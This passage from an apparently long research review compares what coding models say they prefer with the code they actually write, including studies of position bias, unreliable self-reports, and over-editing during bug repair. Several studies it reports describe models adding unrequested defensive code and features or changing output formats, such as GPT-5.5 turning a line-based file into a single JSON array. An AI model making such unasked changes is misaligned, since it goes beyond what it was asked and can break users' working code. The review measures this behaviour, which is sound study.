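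The researchers also found no statistically significant correlation between recommended and actual rankings for any of the language projects, but this result is not very informative. In about half of the combinations, the model used a single language in every response, so all the others tied for last place. With so many ties, the correlation can't reach significance even if the model also recommends that language first. The ties don't affect the count of 7 in 40.

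The two requests also differ. A question about the best language for a trading platform concerns the finished product, while a request for "the initial code" could mean a sketch. A human expert might well write a sketch in Python even if the final system should be in C++. The models may also have chosen Python because they make fewer mistakes in it.

A follow-up with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder makes it less likely that models pass over the languages they recommend because they can't write in them. The researchers added one of three instructions to think about the language before coding. The main language matched the top recommendation in 3 of 10 combinations of model and project under the original prompt, and in 23 of 30 with the added instructions. Asking for a ranked list first worked best, with 8 matches in 10. GPT-4o-mini always wrote the trading platform in Python under the original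 prompt, but always used C++ after listing languages. The researchers did not test whether the programs worked.

GPT-4o-mini could thus name C++ as the right language, but this affected its code only when the text before the code said so. This fits how models generate programs, since a list with C++ at the top makes C++ a likely continuation. Models that reason before they code may close part of the gap between the language they recommend and the one they use, without a special prompt.

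### Newer models add fewer dependencies, but not always less code

Coding agents seem more sparing with libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had proposed to open-source projects. Only 1.3 percent added a new dependency. The agents also used a wider range of libraries, importing 3,988 different external packages, whereas each model in the earlier study had used between 32 and 39 on the benchmark tasks. But established projects often already have the libraries they need, and Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may add few dependencies because they have trouble installing packages.

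Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* examines the same decision in new projects, across five Claude models. Amplifying gave the models requests such as "add caching" and recorded whether they adopted an existing product or wrote their own code. It sells such benchmarks to makers of software tools, so it has a commercial interest in the topic. The share of custom-code choices rose from 11 percent for Sonnet 4.5 to 21 percent for Fable 5. OpenAI's models may show a similar tendency. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, found that Codex and Claude Code had the same top choice in 7 of 12 categories, and that this choice was custom code in 6 of the 7.

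The change is clearest in caching, which means storing results for reuse. When asked to add a cache to a small Python service, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate data store. Fable 5 wrote a small cache with no dependencies and explained that this suited a program running as a single process and could be replaced with Redis later. The explanation cites a relevant circumstance, as one would expect if a norm had guided the choice. But Fable 5 gave this explanation in a summary after writing the code, so it may not describe what produced the choice. In another project, Fable 5 avoided an outside service because only a person could open the account.

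Fewer dependencies didn't always mean less code either. When asked to "add feature flags" (switches that turn features on and off), the older model, Opus 4.6, planned a short configuration module. Fable 5 built a registry of typed flags with overrides, restrictions by subscription plan and several connecting parts. Opus 4.6's answer looks better by the standard of writing no more than the job needs.

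### Choosing between descriptions and choosing between programs

Mokhova and colleagues studied preferences between programs that were already written. Their dataset contains 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The two programs in each pair address the same problem but differ on one of four axes: commenting, modularity (how far the code is divided into functions and modules), readability, and complexity (meaning runtime efficiency). For each pair, three experts from a pool of 73 rated on a six-point scale which program they would choose at work.

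Each of the 13 models chose twice between the two alternatives in each pair. In one session, it read the problem and two short descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and answered A or B. In a fresh session, it saw the two programs instead of the descriptions. The consistency score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the same alternative both times.

The researchers also repeated the test with the options in reverse order. The order-swap score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the same alternative in both orders, which meant answering with a different letter. A model with firm preferences would score 1 on both consistency and order swap, and one that picked letters at random would score about 0.5 on both. A model that always answered A would score 1 on consistency and 0 on order swap.

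| Model | Consistency score | Order-swap score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Prometheus-13B | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Qwen3-8B's consistency score of 0.90 is one of the highest, but it reflects pure position bias, a tendency to choose by place in the list. The model chose the same letter even when the programs were swapped. Prometheus-13B was just as insensitive to the swap but has the lowest consistency score, as would happen if it favoured one letter for descriptions and the other for programs. Even the best order-swap score in the table, GPT-5 mini's 0.63, is closer to a coin flip than to a firm preference.

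Other studies also find position bias, including in larger models. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two pieces of code and compared their choices with those of the developers who had requested the code. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer on 68 percent of the code completions where its verdict stayed the same after the two options were swapped, but on only 56 percent overall. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping two summaries flipped 24 percent of the verdicts for the best of four models and 53 percent for the worst.

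Position bias doesn't rule out a preference, since a person who sees little difference between two programs may also take the first. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Several models had large position biases, but the study estimated the effect of position separately and still found stable preferences between kinds of task. So Qwen3-8B's answers to Mokhova's questions give no evidence of a preference about code, but they don't prove that it has none. Because of position bias, any test that offers a model two programs has to present them in both orders.

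### Why agreement fell below one half

For GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the choice between programs matched the choice between descriptions in only 25 to 35 percent of pairs. If the two choices were unrelated, they should have matched about half the time, unless position bias interfered. Noise doesn't push agreement that far below one half, so something either systematically reversed the models' choices or made them look reversed.

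When both questions were in one conversation, where the model could read its earlier answer, agreement fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0.27 to 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is the opposite of what happened when GPT-4o-mini listed languages before coding, and it makes an artefact more plausible.

Some of the labels are doubtful. One pair contains a plain version of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others, and an extended version that does extra arithmetic to produce two further numbers. The dataset labels the plain version "more computationally complex". A model that preferred efficient code both times could choose the description "less computationally complex" and then the plain program, which would count as a contradiction.

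However, reversed labels throughout the dataset can't fully explain the results. Llama-3-70B was about as steady under the order swap as Gemini 3 Flash, and its consistency score was 0.68, when reversed labels should have made it score low as well. The gap could reflect an error in how the researchers processed the three commercial models' answers, or a real difference between those models and Llama.

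A real reversal could be reasonable, because the descriptions name one quality and leave out its drawbacks. "Less computationally complex code" sounds like a pure improvement, but the program itself may be three times as long. A person could prefer the description and then reject the program without changing standards. The scores also pool all four axes, so they can't be used to tell whether the reversals concern speed, comments or something else.

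### A short function that scales badly

Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs from the complexity axis on which GPT-5 mini and at least one expert had disagreed. One of them asks for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The slower program works by repeated subtraction, along these lines:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if a == b:
        return a
    if a > b:
        return gcd(a - b, b)
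    return gcd(a, b - a)
```

Given 48 and 18, the function reduces the pair to (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and finally (6, 6), then returns 6. The faster program uses division but also computes two coefficients that the problem doesn't ask for. GPT-5 mini strongly preferred the subtraction method, on the grounds that it was "minimal, self-contained" and easy to check. It added that the faster program would be better for very large numbers.

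For 1,000,000 and 1, subtraction takes 999,999 steps and division takes one. The function above would not finish on these inputs, because it calls itself at each step and Python by default stops a program after about a thousand nested calls.

Still, two of the three experts also leaned towards the subtraction version. GPT-5 mini's reasoning resembles a norm of simplicity, with an exception for cases where speed matters. The pair didn't include the obvious third option, a plain division method, which is shorter and much faster than the function above. The model was choosing between two flawed versions, so its choice doesn't show what it would have written itself.

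Another pair has a different flaw, which is that only the slower program completes the task. The task is the knapsack problem, in which a program selects the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The problem statement required both the chosen items and their total value, but the faster program returned only the total value. GPT-5 mini chose the slower, brute-force program partly for this reason, even though the other program scales far better. A model's choice of slower code in this dataset can therefore reflect a preference for complete code.

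The complexity axis does not measure structural simplicity either. The modularity and readability scores come closer, but the modularity score rises with the number of functions per line, and the readability score combines branching with surface features such as line length and comments.

### Comparing the models with the experts

Five of the models also rated the pairs on the experts' six-point scale. Mokhova and colleagues measured disagreement among the experts as the average gap between individual ratings, which was 1.74 points. They measured a model's disagreement with the experts as the gap between its rating and the experts' mean, which averaged 1.49 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the formulas differ, the lower figure doesn't show that the model agreed with the experts better than they agreed with one another.

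Suppose three experts give ratings of 0, 2 and 4. The gaps between pairs of ratings are 2, 2 and 4, which average 2.67. The distances from the mean of 2 are 2, 0 and 2, which average 1.33. The formula used for the models produces smaller numbers from the same ratings, so a model that disagreed with the experts as much as they disagreed with one another would usually appear to disagree less.

Comparisons between models don't have this problem because the models' scores use the same formula. GPT-5 mini's disagreement score was 1.85, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Its overall spread of ratings was closest to the experts', but it often rated individual programs differently than they did. Newer models have since replaced all three commercial models in the study, and these figures may not hold for the replacements.

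### What a model's account of its own code is worth

A mismatch between what a model says it prefers and the code it writes could mean that the model has no norm, or that asking it is a poor way to find out. Economists distinguish stated from revealed preferences because what people say they want often differs from what they choose. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), citing the psychological literature in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that people also often make up explanations for their own behaviour. A programmer who recommends short functions but writes a long one may still hold the norm, and may be embarrassed when a colleague points out the lapse.

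The evidence that models' self-reports are unreliable is fairly strong. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same information, the correlation was 0.28. The most advanced models predicted their own behaviour no better than the others.

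None of the nine evaluations dealt with coding style, but the result suggests a simple explanation for the 83 percent. A model that ranks C++ first for a trading platform may just be repeating programmers' advice, which is common in its training text. Its answer describes good practice in general and is weak evidence of what code it will write.

Self-reports match behaviour better under some conditions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that detailed self-reports predicted behaviour in the same session about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour. When the self-report and the behaviour came from separate sessions, the link disappeared for some behaviours and held for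 others. Mokhova and colleagues used separate sessions in their main test, but their single-conversation version suggests that this doesn't explain the low scores.

A model could also follow a norm that it reports badly. Native speakers apply grammar rules that they can't state. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which models failed at questions about grammar even though they had the underlying competence. Similarly, a norm of simplicity might shape a model's code without showing up in its answers about code.

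Some of these inconsistencies therefore count more than others against an internalised norm. A mismatch between a description and a program is weak evidence, because the description leaves out the drawbacks. A choice between finished programs that changes with their order is stronger evidence, because it involves no self-report and no standard for good code depends on which program comes first. The trading platform also counts against a norm of efficiency, at least for the older models that wrote it in Python. The request said that the platform had to be fast, and the models' recommendations show that they could name a better language for it. They therefore probably knew of alternatives to Python, and may have used it out of habit, because they took the request as a call for a sketch, or because they had difficulty writing good C++.

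## Repairing a one-line bug: how much models change when little is needed

It is hard to tell whether a model has overcomplicated a program without knowing how simple the program could have been. To avoid this problem in *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) deliberately broke working Python functions and asked models to fix them. Undoing the damage restores the function, so the researchers knew a minimal repair in advance.

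Zhu and colleagues started from the reference solutions to 400 problems in BigCodeBench, the benchmark on which models often imported NumPy without needing it. The solutions average about ten lines. The researchers made one or two small changes to each, drawn from a fixed list, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting the end of a range by one. They kept an altered function only if it failed the original tests. Half of the repairs require editing only one token, and none changes more than two lines.

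Repairing a one-line bug leaves much less room for dispute about the simplest answer. When a model's function and a human's differ in length, the extra code in the longer one may do something useful. Here, the broken function differs by a token or two from one that passes all the tests, so the bug can be fixed without changing anything else. The original function may still have been imperfect, and a check for bad input might improve it, but the bug doesn't justify adding one.

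The following function has a fault of this kind. It should return the average of every run of `width` neighbouring numbers, but it stops one run too early:

```python
def moving_average(values, width):
    averages = []
    for i in range(len(values) - width):
        averages.append(sum(values[i:i + width]) / width)
    return averages
```

For the list 2, 4, 6, 8 and a width of 2, it returns 3 and 5 and misses the final 7. Adding `+ 1` inside the call to `range` repairs it. A larger repair could look like this:

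```python
def moving_average(values, width):
    if not values:
        return []
    if width < 1 or width > len(values):
        raise ValueError("width out of range")
    averages = []
    for i in range(len(values) - width + 1):
        averages.append(sum(values[i:i + width]) / width)
    return averages
```

Both repairs return 3, 5 and 7. The first added check makes no difference for any width of at least 1, because the loop already produces an empty list from empty input. The second check makes the large repair stop with an error if the width is greater than the length of the list, whereas the small repair returns an empty list.

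### Measuring the excess

Zhu and colleagues measured the size of a repair by its edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the broken function into the repaired one. They ignored comments and layout, and divided the count by the number of tokens in the longer of the two functions. The excess edit distance is the result for the model's repair minus the result for the minimal repair:

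excess = d(model's repair, broken function) − d(minimal repair, broken function)

Suppose a broken function has 40 tokens, one of which is wrong, and a model returns a function of 50 tokens that is 15 edits away from the broken one. The model's distance is 15/50 = 0.30 and the minimal repair's distance is 1/40 = 0.025. The model's excess is therefore 0.275, compared with 0 for a model that replaces only the wrong token.

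The second measure is added cognitive complexity, the score of the model's function minus that of the minimal repair. Both measures cover only repairs that passed the tests, because otherwise a model could do well by returning the broken function unchanged.

As a check on the measures, three programmers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 95 percent of cases and more faithful to the original in 97 percent. Added cognitive complexity matched their judgement in only about 70 percent. A high excess doesn't always mean unnecessary edits. In a separate audit of 100 high-excess repairs, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and a valid alternative fix in 17, and could not decide on the other 4.

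### How far the models went

One function in the benchmark had an off-by-one boundary error that could be fixed by changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and inserted 60. The new code validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve, and passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Zhu and colleagues gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

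The researchers ran the whole benchmark on 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Each combination received two versions of the request, one that asked only for a fix and one that also asked the model to keep the original code. The table gives results for eight models with extended reasoning turned off or set to its minimum.

| Model | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity | Excess when asked to keep the original code |
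|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 | 0.056 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.079 | 0.31 | 0.049 |
| GLM 5 | 84.0% | 0.097 | 0.24 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 | 0.285 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 0.397 | 2.88 | 0.270 |

GPT-5.5's excess is more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. For a one-token bug in a function of about 100 tokens, the typical length in the benchmark, Opus 4.7's average corresponds to about 8 replaced tokens, and GPT-5.5's to about 31 replaced tokens or 45 added ones. Opus 4.7 also had the higher pass rate, so the larger changes did not make the repairs more reliable.

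These averages combine many small repairs with a few rewrites. Zhu and colleagues also ran five models on a larger set of broken functions and got 8,195 passing repairs. About a third were no larger than the minimal repair, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. Only 6 percent had an excess of 0.5 or more.

Reasoning before the answer had no consistent effect. Under the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models tested with and without it. But GPT-5.4's excess rose from 0.33 to 0.39 with reasoning on, and GPT-5.5's stayed at 0.30 while its added complexity rose from 0.79 to 1.02. Larger models didn't reliably have less excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

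The difficulty of a bug does not fully explain over-editing, because models also over-edit when the bug is easy for them to fix. Models fixed 87 percent of slices with a boundary off by one, an unusually high rate, yet the excess was 0.353, the largest for any kind of bug that Zhu and colleagues list. They suggest that a wrong boundary can look like a sign of a wider problem, such as a missing check on the length of the list, so the model treats the surrounding code as suspect.

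### Defensive checks and rewritten logic

Zhu and colleagues sorted the 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 by the kind of change they contained. A repair could belong to several categories. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, but it had also written 213 of the repairs, so the table also gives the shares without those 213.

| Kind of change | All 530 repairs | The 317 by other models |
|---|---|---|
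| Broad input checks or fallbacks | 64% | 53% |
| Rewritten data flow | 63% | 70% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 35% | 30% |
| New features, such as plots or reports | 24% | 30% |
| Backup resources or built-in data | 3% | 1% |

From these figures, about 81 percent of GPT-5.5's own large repairs contained defensive code. The labels seem fairly reliable. When five models, including GPT-5.5, labeled the same 500 repairs, they agreed well on every category except changed outputs, where agreement was moderate.

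In one task, the fix was to correct a condition so that the function accepted non-empty numeric strings. GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing, separate handling of strings, lists and single values, checks for infinite numbers, and new labels on a plot. In another task, the original function wrote measurements of processor use to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5's repair collected the records and wrote them as a single JSON array at the end. The tests passed, but any program that read the file line by line would have stopped working.

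Input checks are easier to defend than a changed file format, since the models couldn't see the code that calls the function. A careful colleague in that position might fix the bug and mention the missing check to the author. Adding the check unasked means the reviewer has more to read and must work out which change fixed the bug.

### Asking the model to keep the original code

The plain request ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The second version differed only in extending the last sentence with "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

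The added clause reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The mean excess fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6 percent. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 combinations. The averages for edit size include only passing repairs, so they cover slightly different tasks under the two requests, but a two-point change in the pass rate is too small to account for much of the drop in excess.

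Some of the unrequested changes had probably broken working code, since the pass rate was higher with less extra code. If the extra code had been preventing mistakes, removing some of it should have led to more failures.

Lack of ability is also an unlikely explanation for much of the excess, since the same models wrote smaller correct repairs when asked. Stricter wording worked even better on Qwen3-14B, the only model on which Zhu and colleagues compared several instructions. Its excess was 0.123 under the plain request, 0.074 with the clause about keeping the original code, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a budget of three edited lines. The pass rate stayed between 79 and 81 percent. Training can also reduce the excess, but prompting alone can remove much of it.

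However, GPT-5.5 with the instruction still had more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it. Opus 4.7 behaved more like a model with an internalised norm, because it made fairly small repairs by default. GPT-5.5 made small repairs more often when told to, which is evidence that it followed an instruction.

### Whether the wording invites the extra code

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the results arise because the models behave as if the user had asked for robust code, while the benchmark measures whether they recover the original function. The added clause helps because it is an instruction to preserve the existing code.

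The wording of the plain request gives this account some support. It asks the model to "fix and complete" the function and describes the code as what the user has written "so far". Both phrases suggest unfinished work. The prompt also tells the model to look in the function's docstring for the requirements, so a model that compares the code with the docstring and adds a missing check could be doing what the user asked. Zhu and colleagues varied the instruction to preserve code but always compared it with this same request, so the excess might be lower if the prompt said only "fix this bug".

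Still, the wording can't explain why Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 responded so differently to it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) found that models over-edit even when the request leaves no doubt about the task. Chai and colleagues had models insert one to four single-line bugs into programs from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, then told nine models to repair the programs with minimal edits. They scored each repair on precision, which is roughly the share of edited lines that the fix needed, and recall, the share of bugs fixed. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both but edits eight lines, its recall is 100 percent and its precision is 2/8, or 25 percent.

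| Model, told to edit minimally | Precision | Recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 81% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 84% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 66% | 77% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45% | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 40% | 72% | 76% |

GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most of the lines it edited were unrelated to the bugs. These results exclude 1,838 easy programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. With those included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision, the share of its edits that were related to the bugs, was still only 50 percent.

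Chai and colleagues also tested the models on a sample of the programs without the instruction to make minimal edits. Precision fell for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points, so its good score in the table comes mostly from following that instruction. GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20 percent. The instruction therefore matters a great deal, but GPT-5.1-Codex over-edited heavily with or without it. Claude Code still over-edited when it worked as an agent with feedback from tests, reaching a precision of only about 50 percent.

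The two newer models also rank in the same order on a second set of programs with longer bugs, where Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 78 percent and GPT-5.5 had 61 percent. This time GPT-5.5 had the higher pass rate, at 84 percent against 76 percent, so weaker debugging can't explain its larger edits on both benchmarks.

Asking for minimal edits seems to reduce defensive code more than it reduces other unnecessary changes. When Chai and colleagues examined repairs that fixed every bug but changed too much, they classed 10 percent of the cases as redundant checks and 67 percent as changes to blocks that were already correct. Zhu and colleagues found defensive code in 64 percent of the large repairs they labeled. The two studies sampled and labeled repairs differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

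### Difficulty, memory and house style

If misreading the task doesn't fully explain why models rewrite working code, the difficulty of the bug probably plays a part. In an early pilot, Chai and colleagues tested frontier models on bugs made by simple operator changes, and the models reached at least 90 percent on both precision and pass rate. A model that identifies the fault immediately has less reason to change anything else. But the slice bugs show that models can also over-edit when a bug is easy for them to fix.

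Memorisation might also explain over-editing. BigCodeBench is public, so a model that saw a solution in training might reproduce it instead of repairing the buggy version. Chai and colleagues tested this by having models paraphrase the reference solutions before inserting the bugs. If memorisation were the main cause, precision should have risen sharply, but it rose by only about 3 percentage points, from 73 to 76.

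Even that small rise has another possible cause, since the rewriting may have brought the programs closer to the way models tend to write. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) examined this tendency directly. Five models wrote functions in Rust, and then each model made the same kinds of change to its own functions and to the other four models' functions. The changes came from real open-source projects. For each task, the researchers scored the size of the five models' edits from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

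The four models with public weights usually changed their own code less than other models' code. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.24 on its own functions and 0.38 on those by Olmo3 7B. The difference went in this direction in 14 of 16 pairings, but only 7 of the differences were statistically significant. Olmo3 7B once made the requested change to a function by Qwen3.5 but also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such preference.

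This looks like a habit rather than a standard for good code. When a model rewrites a function, it is most likely to use the names and constructions it usually uses. A norm of minimal change would have to counter that tendency, and it would protect `tmp_dir` no matter who had written it. One weakness of the comparison is that the tasks differ between models, because Zhong and colleagues could use only functions that each model had written correctly. Some of the gap may therefore reflect easier tasks.

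Zhong and colleagues also gave Olmo3 7B a strict prompt that listed things to leave alone, such as variable names and control flow. Its edits became slightly smaller on code by three of the models and larger on code by the other two, whereas Zhu and colleagues found a uniform improvement. Telling a model to change only what is necessary helps little if it can't work out what that is, and the Rust edits were much harder than undoing a one-token fault. Olmo3 7B passed all the tests on at most a quarter of them.

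### Asking for quality in general

Users often ask for something vaguer than "keep as much of the original code as possible", such as clean or maintainable code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested ten techniques for improving code written by Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. One technique was an instruction that named the desired quality. The study measured maintainability by the number of issues that SonarQube, an automatic code checker, reported per thousand lines.

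With a single call to the model, the instruction increased the number of issues per thousand lines for all four models. Their solutions had 21 to 29 without the instruction and 4.0 to 7.1 more with it. The solutions also became 9 to 14 percent longer, so the total number of issues per solution rose too. Cognitive complexity barely changed, and the grades that two models gave the code for readability and maintainability did not consistently improve.

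These results don't cleanly compare specific and general instructions. Kadam's tasks involved writing new code or improving existing code, not fixing a known bug. Even the prompts without the general request for quality stated a specific requirement, such as a rule about naming or comments, so the experiment measured what the general request adds to a specific one. A fair test would give the same models the same broken functions with each kind of instruction.

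The difference may arise because a model can compare its output with the original code, or count three edited lines, but has no similar check for "maintainable". Documentation, extra checks and extra helper functions can all look like good practice, and each makes the program longer. The four models in Kadam's test typically responded to a request for maintainable code by writing more, whereas a programmer who had absorbed the maxim about keeping things simple might have removed something.

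## Training or steering a model towards smaller and simpler code

A user who wants small repairs has to ask for them in every request, but training could make them the default. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about four billion parameters, to repair code with as few edits as possible. They then tested it on kinds of faults that were absent from its training, to see whether it had learned to keep changes small in general or had only learned particular fixes.

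### Rewarding the smallest repair that works

The training material consisted of 4,141 programs, which Zhu and colleagues had broken with one to ten small faults each. The faults were of the same kinds as in their benchmark. They compared four training methods:

- Imitating minimal repairs: the model trains on repairs that undo the faults and change nothing else.
- Imitating its own smallest repairs: the model writes eight repairs of each program and then trains on the three smallest that pass the tests.
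- Preference pairs: direct preference optimisation uses the same eight attempts, with the smallest passing repair preferred to the largest.
- Reinforcement learning: the model writes 16 repairs of each program, and each one receives a reward.

The reward depends on the tests and on the excess edit distance, the same measure as in the benchmark:

reward = 0.1 − excess, if the repair passes the tests

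reward = −0.2, if it fails

A minimal repair earns 0.1. A passing repair with an excess of 0.3 earns 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess earns less.

Training compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for attempts at the same program. Suppose a model makes four attempts: a minimal repair, a passing repair with an excess of 0.2, a passing repair with an excess of 0.4, and a failure. The rewards are 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, with an average of −0.125. Training makes the first two attempts more likely because their rewards are above the average. It makes the other two less likely, and it discourages the third attempt more strongly than the fourth, even though the third passes.

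Few programmers would rank the two that way, and the rule could make a weak model less likely to fix bugs it can only fix clumsily. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) uses a similar training method but reduces this risk by applying the edit penalty only when the model's repairs are correct enough.

### Faults that were not in the training data

Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on the familiar kinds of fault and on 20 new ones. One of the new kinds swaps Python's `any` and `all`, as in this function:

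```python
def all_positive(values):
    return any(v > 0 for v in values)
```

The function should return `True` only if every value is positive, but it also returns `True` for the list 1, −2. The familiar faults included wrong comparisons, so a model that had only learned to undo those faults might change `>` to `>=`, which wouldn't fix the function.

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar faults | Excess, familiar faults | Pass rate, new faults | Excess, new faults | Pass rate, LiveCodeBench |
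|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating minimal repairs | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference pairs | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated minimal repairs did best on familiar faults and by far the worst on new ones, where it fixed fewer than half of the programs. Its tiny excess on new faults is not very informative, because the average covers only the repairs that passed. It also became much worse at writing contest programs from scratch, passing 17.7 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 32.6 percent for the untrained model. It seems to have learned to reverse a list of known faults and lost some of its general ability in the process.

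Reinforcement learning generalized better. The pass rate and the excess were almost the same on new faults as on familiar ones, and the LiveCodeBench score did not fall. Training on preference pairs gave about the same pass rate on new faults, but almost twice the excess.

The main comparison has no untrained model for repairs, so these figures don't show how much the training changed. A rerun with exactly one fault per program does include one. In that rerun, reinforcement learning reduced the excess by about three quarters, from 0.089 to 0.024, and left the pass rate almost unchanged, at 75.3 percent compared with 74.5 percent for the untrained model. Training on preference pairs reduced the excess further, to 0.013, but the pass rate fell to 64.0 percent.

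Reinforcement learning used 16 attempts per program and the methods based on the model's own repairs used eight, but the extra attempts don't explain reinforcement learning's advantage. With eight attempts, it still reached a pass rate of 76.3 percent and an excess of 0.030 on new faults.

The effect also carried over from artificial faults in Python to real bugs in Java. Zhu and colleagues used bugs from Defects4J, a collection from open-source projects, and kept only those that a programmer had fixed within a single method.

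| Model | Bugs fixed | Tokens changed per repair | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4 billion parameters, after training | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| 14 billion parameters, after training | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

The average edit sizes come from the small number of bugs the models fixed, and a model may have fixed different bugs before and after training. Still, both models made smaller changes in a language that the training had not covered. They also changed about 35 tokens per repair on average, so they had not just learned to alter one or two tokens.

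Penalising edits may have a drawback that this experiment missed. *PreciseCoder* (2026) argues that the size of an edit is only weakly related to whether it passes the tests, so penalising size gives up some correct repairs to get smaller ones. But when Zhu and colleagues penalised excess edits as well as rewarding passed tests, the pass rate on new faults rose from 73.5 to 78.2 percent. Their faults all had tiny fixes, so smaller edits were also more likely to be correct. Rewarding the model only for keeping excess edits small, without any tests, gave a pass rate of 77.5 percent. The objection is stronger for bugs that need a larger change.

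*PreciseCoder* uses a different score, based on both the test result and the size of the edit. Three newer Qwen models trained with it made edits averaging 3 lines, down from between 7 and 15, and their pass rates stayed level with those from training on tests alone. So learning to make small repairs doesn't depend on one particular reward, and models of up to 27 billion parameters can do it.

### Whether the model learned a preference or a skill

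Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is "largely a learnable preference rather than a new coding skill". Their main argument is that a small adapter can hold most of it. An adapter is a set of extra numbers that developers train while leaving the model's own parameters fixed. In the usual design, it adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix in the model. Full training can change all one million numbers in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, while an adapter for that matrix has 2,000 numbers at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64.

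| Adapter rank | Pass rate, new faults | Excess, new faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 0.166 |
| 8 | 77.5% | 0.112 |
| 16 | 80.5% | 0.087 |
| 32 | 79.5% | 0.065 |
| 64 | 79.7% | 0.051 |
| Full training | 78.2% | 0.050 |

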